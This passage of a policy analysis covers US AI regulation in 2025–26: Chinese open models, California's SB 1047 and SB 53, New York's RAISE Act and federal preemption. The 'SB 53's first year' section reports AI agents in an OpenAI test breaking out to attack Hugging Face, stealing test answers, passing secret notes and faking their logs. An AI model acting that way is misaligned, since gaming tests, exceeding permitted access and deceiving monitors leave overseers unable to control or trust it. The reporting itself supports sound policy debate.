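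Masnick replies in the rest of his title that Anthropic only wants to ban everything that makes open models good. This is an unfair description of the tests, which would also apply to Claude. But they would burden open models more, because their developers can't monitor users or block dangerous requests after release. A bad result might prevent an open model from being released at all. Anthropic sells only closed models, and it would gain commercially from a rule requiring these tests and from a crackdown on distillation. But Amodei had held these positions for years, and he refused to sign a letter that nearly all his competitors had signed, so he seems to believe in them, even though they also benefit his company.

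### What the White House decided

Parts of the administration had wanted to act since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists their plans from that year, which included an official warning about Chinese labs and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting the labs on its Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to trade with. Officials who feared the plans would hurt innovation blocked all of them, but some of those officials had left by July 2026. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies' dealings with Chinese makers of open models. After Silicon Valley protested, they backed off for the time being and turned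 to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

On August 4 officials told AI companies what their voluntary testing framework would cover. They did not publish the framework, so press accounts rely on people who knew its contents. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported an exemption for open models made by American companies. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one for open models in general. According to the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese open models would also be exempt. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because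 the framework asks developers to volunteer closed models before release and has no power over the Chinese developer Moonshot. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

OpenAI may have to wait for government tests before it sells a new model, while anyone can download a Chinese open-weights model the day it is released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed labs more than Chinese competition. But the administration's support for open weights had limits. The White House left them off its August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

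Three people told Reuters that in November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure than a ban, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. AsiaOne's reprint of the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), gives Airbnb as an example, because its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the Chinese ones only through American providers. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and the administration had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over their open models.

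### Restricting Chinese models or outcompeting them

An expert told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such, and that the worry was about Chinese models that happened to be open-weights. Security hawks share that worry but disagree about the remedy.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist or sanctions | Cut the Chinese lab off from American business | Anyone can still download published weights |
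| Ban on use by American companies | Remove Chinese models from ordinary products | Criminals and foreign companies carry on |
| Mandatory disclosure | Embarrass companies that use them | Some will put up with it to save money |
| Tests for every capable model | Keep models that fail off the American market | Stopping a release abroad needs Beijing's help |
| Better American open models | Give companies a reason to switch | China can download these too |

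Zhipu, another Chinese developer, already illustrates the weakness of a blacklist. It is on the Entity List, yet its weights are public. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American lab found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April. The committee estimates that removing such a model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of compute.

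That report, written with the House committee on China after a seven-month investigation, does not fully support either side. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison supports acting early, but they also found that America had no competitive open model at the price companies wanted, and their recommendations begin with building one. Two senior House Republicans likewise urged Trump to back cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, also welcomed the disclosure plan and warned that running a Chinese model on American servers does not remove every risk.

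Hawks who want to outcompete China with open models have to accept what Khosla and Gladstone feared in 2024, that the People's Liberation Army can download a good American model too. They have to argue that Chinese models are now good enough that the army gains little from American ones. That is plausible for summarizing documents but much less so for hacking, where a frontier American open model would give China new capabilities. A hawk could therefore support American open models in general but oppose releasing the most capable one, and open-weights advocates would disagree with them about that model.

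### How far open models are behind

The trade-off depends on the gap between open and closed models, which varies by task. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But K3 was closer to the frontier in coding than in hacking, so it did not prove Amodei wrong. By November the House committees had concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead, particularly in cybersecurity.

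American open models also trailed the Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the intelligence index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 53.9.

A six-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If the House committees are right about Zhipu, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders five months to repair their software before people could download a model with similar hacking skills. Comparisons of released models leave out the stronger ones that closed labs haven't released, so China may be further behind the true frontier than it looks. That reassures hawks who care about America's lead, but it is less useful to regulators, who need to know how soon a capability that one company withholds will appear in a model anyone can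 download.

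## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

While Washington argued over open and closed models, California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who has since won a seat in Congress, wrote two bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 with the support of Elon Musk and the actors' union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, asked for much less, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The following summer, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and state officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to report it.

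### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In the summer of 2024, no model was publicly known to have met the first pair of thresholds. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

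Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the developer would test for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed serious crimes with little supervision. The developer would have had to follow the plan and publish a redacted version. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything but training and testing.

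A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

The standard for developers was reasonable care, as in ordinary negligence law. A court could consider whether a company's plan was worse than those of comparable developers, so a lab that fell behind its rivals on safety would have been easier to sue. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to any damages.

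Wiener's original bill, from February 2024, was stricter. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if the developer reasonably believed that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modifications. Lawmakers then amended the bill at least six times. In June they added the $100 million threshold. In August they dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, replaced a proposed regulatory division with a nine-member board, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care.

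Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and did more than any other company to reshape the bill, but never fully endorsed it. After the changes, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the company's reservation that some aspects remained "concerning or ambiguous to us".

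### Who wanted the bill and who fought it

The bill's supporters had little else in common. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won computing's Turing Award and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, thought the bill sensibly balanced those dangers against AI's promise. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it.

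The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, spent 118 days on strike in 2023, partly over studios' use of digital replicas of performers. SB 1047 did not mention replicas. The union was probably more interested in establishing that a state could regulate AI companies despite the companies' objections than in the bill's testing for biological weapons risks.

Encode Justice, a youth group and official sponsor of SB 1047, began with the concerns of AI ethics critics. A California teenager founded it in 2020 to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithm. It campaigned for SB 1047 alongside another sponsor, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality.

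The opponents were just as mixed. Google, Meta and OpenAI said the bill might hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI also argued that the federal government should set such rules, The Decoder reported. Andreessen Horowitz repeated its argument against licensing.

Open-weights advocates objected more specifically to how SB 1047 treated published models. Meta said that liability under the bill would discourage open releases, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised concerns of their own. The bill's text partly supports the objection. It exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule, but a developer still had to test what other people could do to its model after training, and to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. Safeguards are easy to remove from published weights,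 so anyone who published a covered model would have had to judge its risk as if it had no safeguards, which catastrophic-risk advocates think is the right way to judge it.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would also harm universities and small developers that depend on open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs, but many academics without such ties agreed with her. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li and called the bill ill-informed. Eight other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local recalled in September 2026. Opposition from these Democrats let Newsom reject a bill from his own party without appearing to side only with industry.

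### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill's supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than 40 years.

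*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gave three main reasons for the veto. The first was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove equally dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 later supported this point, because its training compute was far below the bill's threshold. But this is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom then signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds one for revenue.

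He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Judging risk by setting makes sense for a model that screens job applicants, since the danger depends on how the model is used. It makes less sense for weapons, because a general chatbot that helps customers with recipes could also help someone make nerve gas, and the developer doesn't control what people ask. The bill's duties were in any case about critical harms, so a company would not have needed a separate safety case for ordinary uses such as recipes.

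Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but his best argument against the bill was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. In 2024 the evidence of catastrophic risk came mostly from laboratory tests, and detailed rules based on it might have been the wrong ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries about catastrophic risk, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This is a fair description of the safety plans, but it understates the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The bill's audits and incident reports would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

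### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked Li, the bill's best-known academic critic, to help find an alternative. She led a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices but require them to disclose those practices and let outsiders check them. They cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on smoking and cancer. They also recommended that developers report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily, and they warned against relying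 on one fixed threshold to decide which models a law covers.

Wiener's SB 53 had started early in 2025 as mainly a whistleblower measure, which disappointed safety advocates who wanted reporting and audits, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On July 9 he added disclosure requirements for the largest AI companies, based on the report that an opponent of SB 1047 had helped produce.

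In early September, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents, which removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
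|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses its methods, publishes them and must follow them |
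| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Oversight | Nine-member board | No new board; the emergency services office receives reports |
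| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Public computing | Plan for a state cluster, CalCompute | Same |

SB 53 also includes a new requirement that large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

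SB 53 kept two provisions from SB 1047 largely because particular allies wanted them. Whistleblower protection served the lab employees who had spoken up in 2024. CalCompute was meant to provide public computing for universities and others who could not afford large amounts of it, which gave antitrust progressives and labor groups a reason to care about a bill that was otherwise about pandemics and rogue models. Unions were to hold three of the 14 seats on the consortium planning CalCompute, and ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups were to hold another three.

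Neither group got everything it wanted. SB 53 only sets up the planning for CalCompute, and even that needed separate funding. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaint that late amendments left too few people eligible for protection. Under the final definition, an engineer who happens to discover a hidden danger may not qualify if managing such risks isn't part of the job, and contractors don't qualify at all.

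### Who changed position, and why

The Senate passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It passed the final version, which included disclosure duties, by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Senate vote on SB 1047 had been 30 to 9, so two rounds of concessions had won over hardly any senators. Support in the Assembly did rise, from 48 votes to 59. The concessions mattered most to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust and still encourage innovation.

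SB 53's narrower text also explains some of the change in industry positions. Anthropic moved from qualified support for SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53. Meta had opposed SB 1047, but TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a step toward balancing guardrails with innovation. SB 53 had no reasonable-care standard for modified copies, which had been Meta's main worry as a publisher of open weights. Still, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that Meta had just launched a political committee in California to fight AI regulation.

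Andreessen Horowitz did not change its position. It said the bill put startups at a disadvantage, even though the $500 million revenue threshold exempted nearly all its startups from the full duties, and any startup that did not train a frontier model had no duties at all. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that the firm's lawyers also argued that state AI bills risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. California legislators could not resolve that objection by amending the bill, because the firm objected to any state regulation of model development. It wanted a federal law to override state rules.

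Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, and three others opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

OpenAI is the best test of whether positions on SB 53 depend on the law's text or on politics, because its position changed while the text stayed the same. In 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they met federal or European standards. SB 53 partly granted this by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, still objected to state-by-state regulation. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to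 ask for changes.

OpenAI's explanation was partly political. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company now favored "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard, because Congress had passed no substantial law. Congress had not passed one in 2025 either, so this cannot be the whole reason. What had changed was that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and California's attorney general was investigating.

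### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in the same way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Like SB 1047, that version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties reached $30 million. Catastrophic-risk advocates supported it, and Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors opposed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, criticized California for giving up safety and liability provisions, but Governor Kathy Hochul soon made similar concessions. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. It is still stricter than SB 53 in places, with incident reports due within 72 hours, fines of up to $3 million for repeat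 violations and a dedicated state office. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in all three states' laws.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first serious test was the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI's agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet during an internal cybersecurity test, and they were trying to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

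At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law names four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but nobody had died or lost $1 billion.

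The fourth fits better because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, as the agents appear to have done by faking logs. But it excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it, and the agents were taking a test. Regulators could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. They would still have had to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

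Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and the bill's text makes this likely. It would have required a company to report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when the company's technical controls failed critically. The incident had to have demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but it counted even if no one had been hurt. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed the increase in risk, but a company with 72 hours to decide might well have reported the hack to be safe.

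Audits might also have helped. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 1047's auditors would have had access to unredacted records and would have been required to assess the company's internal controls. But they would have audited only once a year, so they could have missed the hack while it was happening.

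Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the letter to Newsom opposing SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret signing, and Khanna still wanted a federal regulator. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 and said that he had designed it to be updated. A more basic problem may be that nobody can tell whether the law is working. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

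OpenAI's proposed fix would make developers monitor models still in training or testing for incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but might not cover secret notes and false logs inside OpenAI, which a catastrophic-risk advocate would find at least as worrying.

California has since brought back pieces of the bill Newsom vetoed. On September 9, 2026, he signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a state registry by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not conduct AI audits. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards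 before national and international ones were ready. Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws, but say that California must make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. They are partly judging their own work, because two of them, Scott Singer and Cuéllar, helped produce the 2025 report behind the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. The emergency services office must give the Legislature its first annual summary of incidents on January 1, 2027, but the current definitions don't require the summary to mention the Hugging Face hack.

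## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI regulation for ten years, which would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, a law it had not yet passed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The coalition behind that vote included Republican governors, labor unions, Steve Bannon and people who fear that AI could kill everyone. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal duties for frontier developers in return for a shorter and narrower suspension of state laws. Much of the coalition rejected the proposal, and by early December 2026 Congress had neither overridden state AI laws nor passed a frontier safety law.

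### How the moratorium entered the budget bill

The House provision would have stopped states and cities from enforcing existing or new laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and no federal rules would have replaced those laws. States could still have enforced laws that treat AI like any other tool. For example, a state could have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have enforced a rule written for chatbots.

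Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's budget package. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Republicans could pass it without any Democratic votes. But Senate rules require every provision in such a bill to affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, therefore rewrote it as a condition on broadband grants. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have had to suspend their AI laws.

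Many people who later fought the moratorium missed it at first. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no. The bill passed 215 to 214, so she could have defeated it alone, although Republican leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium to keep her vote.

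### Why each group opposed it

Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported the budget bill and Trump's goal of American AI dominance but objected to a clause that would take away "states' powers to protect our citizens".

State legislators had laws to defend. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass AI-related protections for children. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded to the moratorium until 2027. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, told Woolf that companies should not "beta-test on our kids". Child-safety groups made the same case about chatbots, which several states were starting to regulate.

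Bannon thought it absurd to free "tech bros" from regulation for a decade. Josh Hawley was among the first senators to call for killing the proposal, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Some of the right's hostility was religious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traces it to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to create a machine that would supersede humans. But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House that May wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not to slow down.

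Senators on the left, such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, opposed preemption because they wanted more regulation of technology companies and did not expect a Republican Congress to pass it. Unions had similar reasons, since they had been winning protections at the state level, including California's 2024 limits on digital replicas of performers.

The ten-year moratorium would have covered most or all of the period in which catastrophic-risk advocates expect AI to become dangerous. No state had a frontier safety law in force in June 2025, but New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act and SB 53 was moving through California's. The moratorium would have made both unenforceable.

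None of these groups had to say what the states should do with the power they kept. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state", a goal that union organizers and pause advocates are unlikely to share.

### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

Days before the vote, Cruz tried to split the coalition by negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a 2024 law against imitating performers' voices with AI. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones on children's online safety and people's likenesses. Even an exempt law, however, could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

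Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she abandoned the deal. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium.

Republicans held 53 seats. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled, and together with the 47 members of the Democratic caucus they made 50 votes for removal. An amendment fails on a tie, so on those numbers Blackburn had the deciding vote. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another group that lobbied for safeguards, recalled that the contest ended once everyone realized the votes weren't there. Even Cruz then voted for removal.

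The 99 to 1 vote greatly exaggerates the coalition's strength. Perhaps 50 Republicans would have accepted some version of the moratorium a day before, and most of them were still in the Senate when its supporters tried again.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were again circulating language that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard. Much of the summer's coalition objected again, and in early December Republican leaders left the language out of the bill.

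Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any federal broadband money left over after they had paid for new networks. Finally, it asked White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws in place, an exemption that might have won over some of the moratorium's opponents.

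Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the administration kept looking for ways around that limit. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

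The order did not stop the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. Colorado instead weakened its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed many important requirements for safety and testing. Colorado legislators had been trying to soften the law since before the order, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

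### What the Great American AI Act offered

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released their proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page draft for comment. Two more members from each party joined them. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered something in return for preemption.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes most of the draft's terms. The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they judged catastrophic risk, protected unpublished model weights, responded to serious incidents and controlled the risks of using models internally. It defined catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

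The draft went further than SB 53 in at least two ways. It would have required outside audits of the largest labs every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), whereas California had dropped audits from its bill. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, or $30 million for a violation that lasted a month, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reports and whistleblower protections among the draft's requirements. The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing team.

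In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Laws on the use or deployment of AI would have stayed in force.

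So the headline on the Tech Times article overstates what the draft would have done, since most consumer protection laws concern how businesses use AI. But the line between development and use is not always clear. Suppose a state bars chatbots from giving children instructions for self-harm. A company might comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, which seems to concern use, or by retraining the model, which seems to concern development. A company that wanted to escape the rule would argue in court that the rule regulates development.

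### Who turned it down

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labor and civil society groups were among the draft's opponents, but considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, though three Democrats had helped to release it.

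The refusals of two groups that worry about catastrophic risk were among the most telling, because the draft gave them much of what they had asked for. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling while the technology was changing fast, and that states had protected families for two decades while Congress failed to act.

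Steinhauser was more favorable. He praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably met that test on frontier safety, since it included audits, which California lacked, and heavier fines. Steinhauser complained that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. But the draft would have left most state laws in those areas in place, so his comparison would count against it only if courts had read "development" broadly.

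ARI also ran ads against Trahan in Massachusetts, urging her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The campaign began earlier in the week of the draft's release, before the public could read the terms, which suggests that ARI objected to preemption itself more than to the draft's particular terms. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the ads left out the draft's safety measures and focused heavily on preemption's alleged links to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A three-year limit on laws about model development has only a remote connection to a school shooting.

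### Can an alliance built to block make a trade?

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who says he likes the draft, attributes ARI's actions to the alliance it had joined, not to foolishness. To beat the moratorium, safety groups allied with child-safety campaigners, unions and populists of the left and right. He argues that this kind of alliance is very good at mobilizing against an industry bill, but that its members agree on little else, and most would never give up states' power to regulate AI in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models.

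The draft's terms support this. Audits for catastrophic risk mattered a lot to catastrophic-risk advocates and hardly at all to a union, but both would have lost the chance to seek state laws on AI development. If ARI had accepted, it would have taken the gains while its allies shared the losses, and they would have had little reason to help ARI the next time it needed them.

Leicht thinks the draft was unlikely to pass anyway, and he worries more about how it failed. Members of Congress who care about frontier safety but disagree with the alliance on copyright, privacy or jobs have now seen what happened to Trahan, and may avoid the subject. Leicht would like to see more safety organizations with different allies, so that one could back a trade while another opposed it.

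Leicht also sets out the other side's reasoning. One argument is that safety groups should defeat premature deals because state laws were multiplying and voters were paying more attention to AI, which would make the next offer better. Another is that the broad alliance is needed to pass a law as well as to block one, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to pass technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against labor and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this second argument seriously but notes that a bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it would need Republican support.

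Delay matters more to catastrophic-risk advocates than to their allies. A union can wait three years for a better law on workplace software, while someone who expects superintelligence in that time has to regard each year without federal audits as dangerous. But the same person also has reason to fear a three-year freeze on state action.

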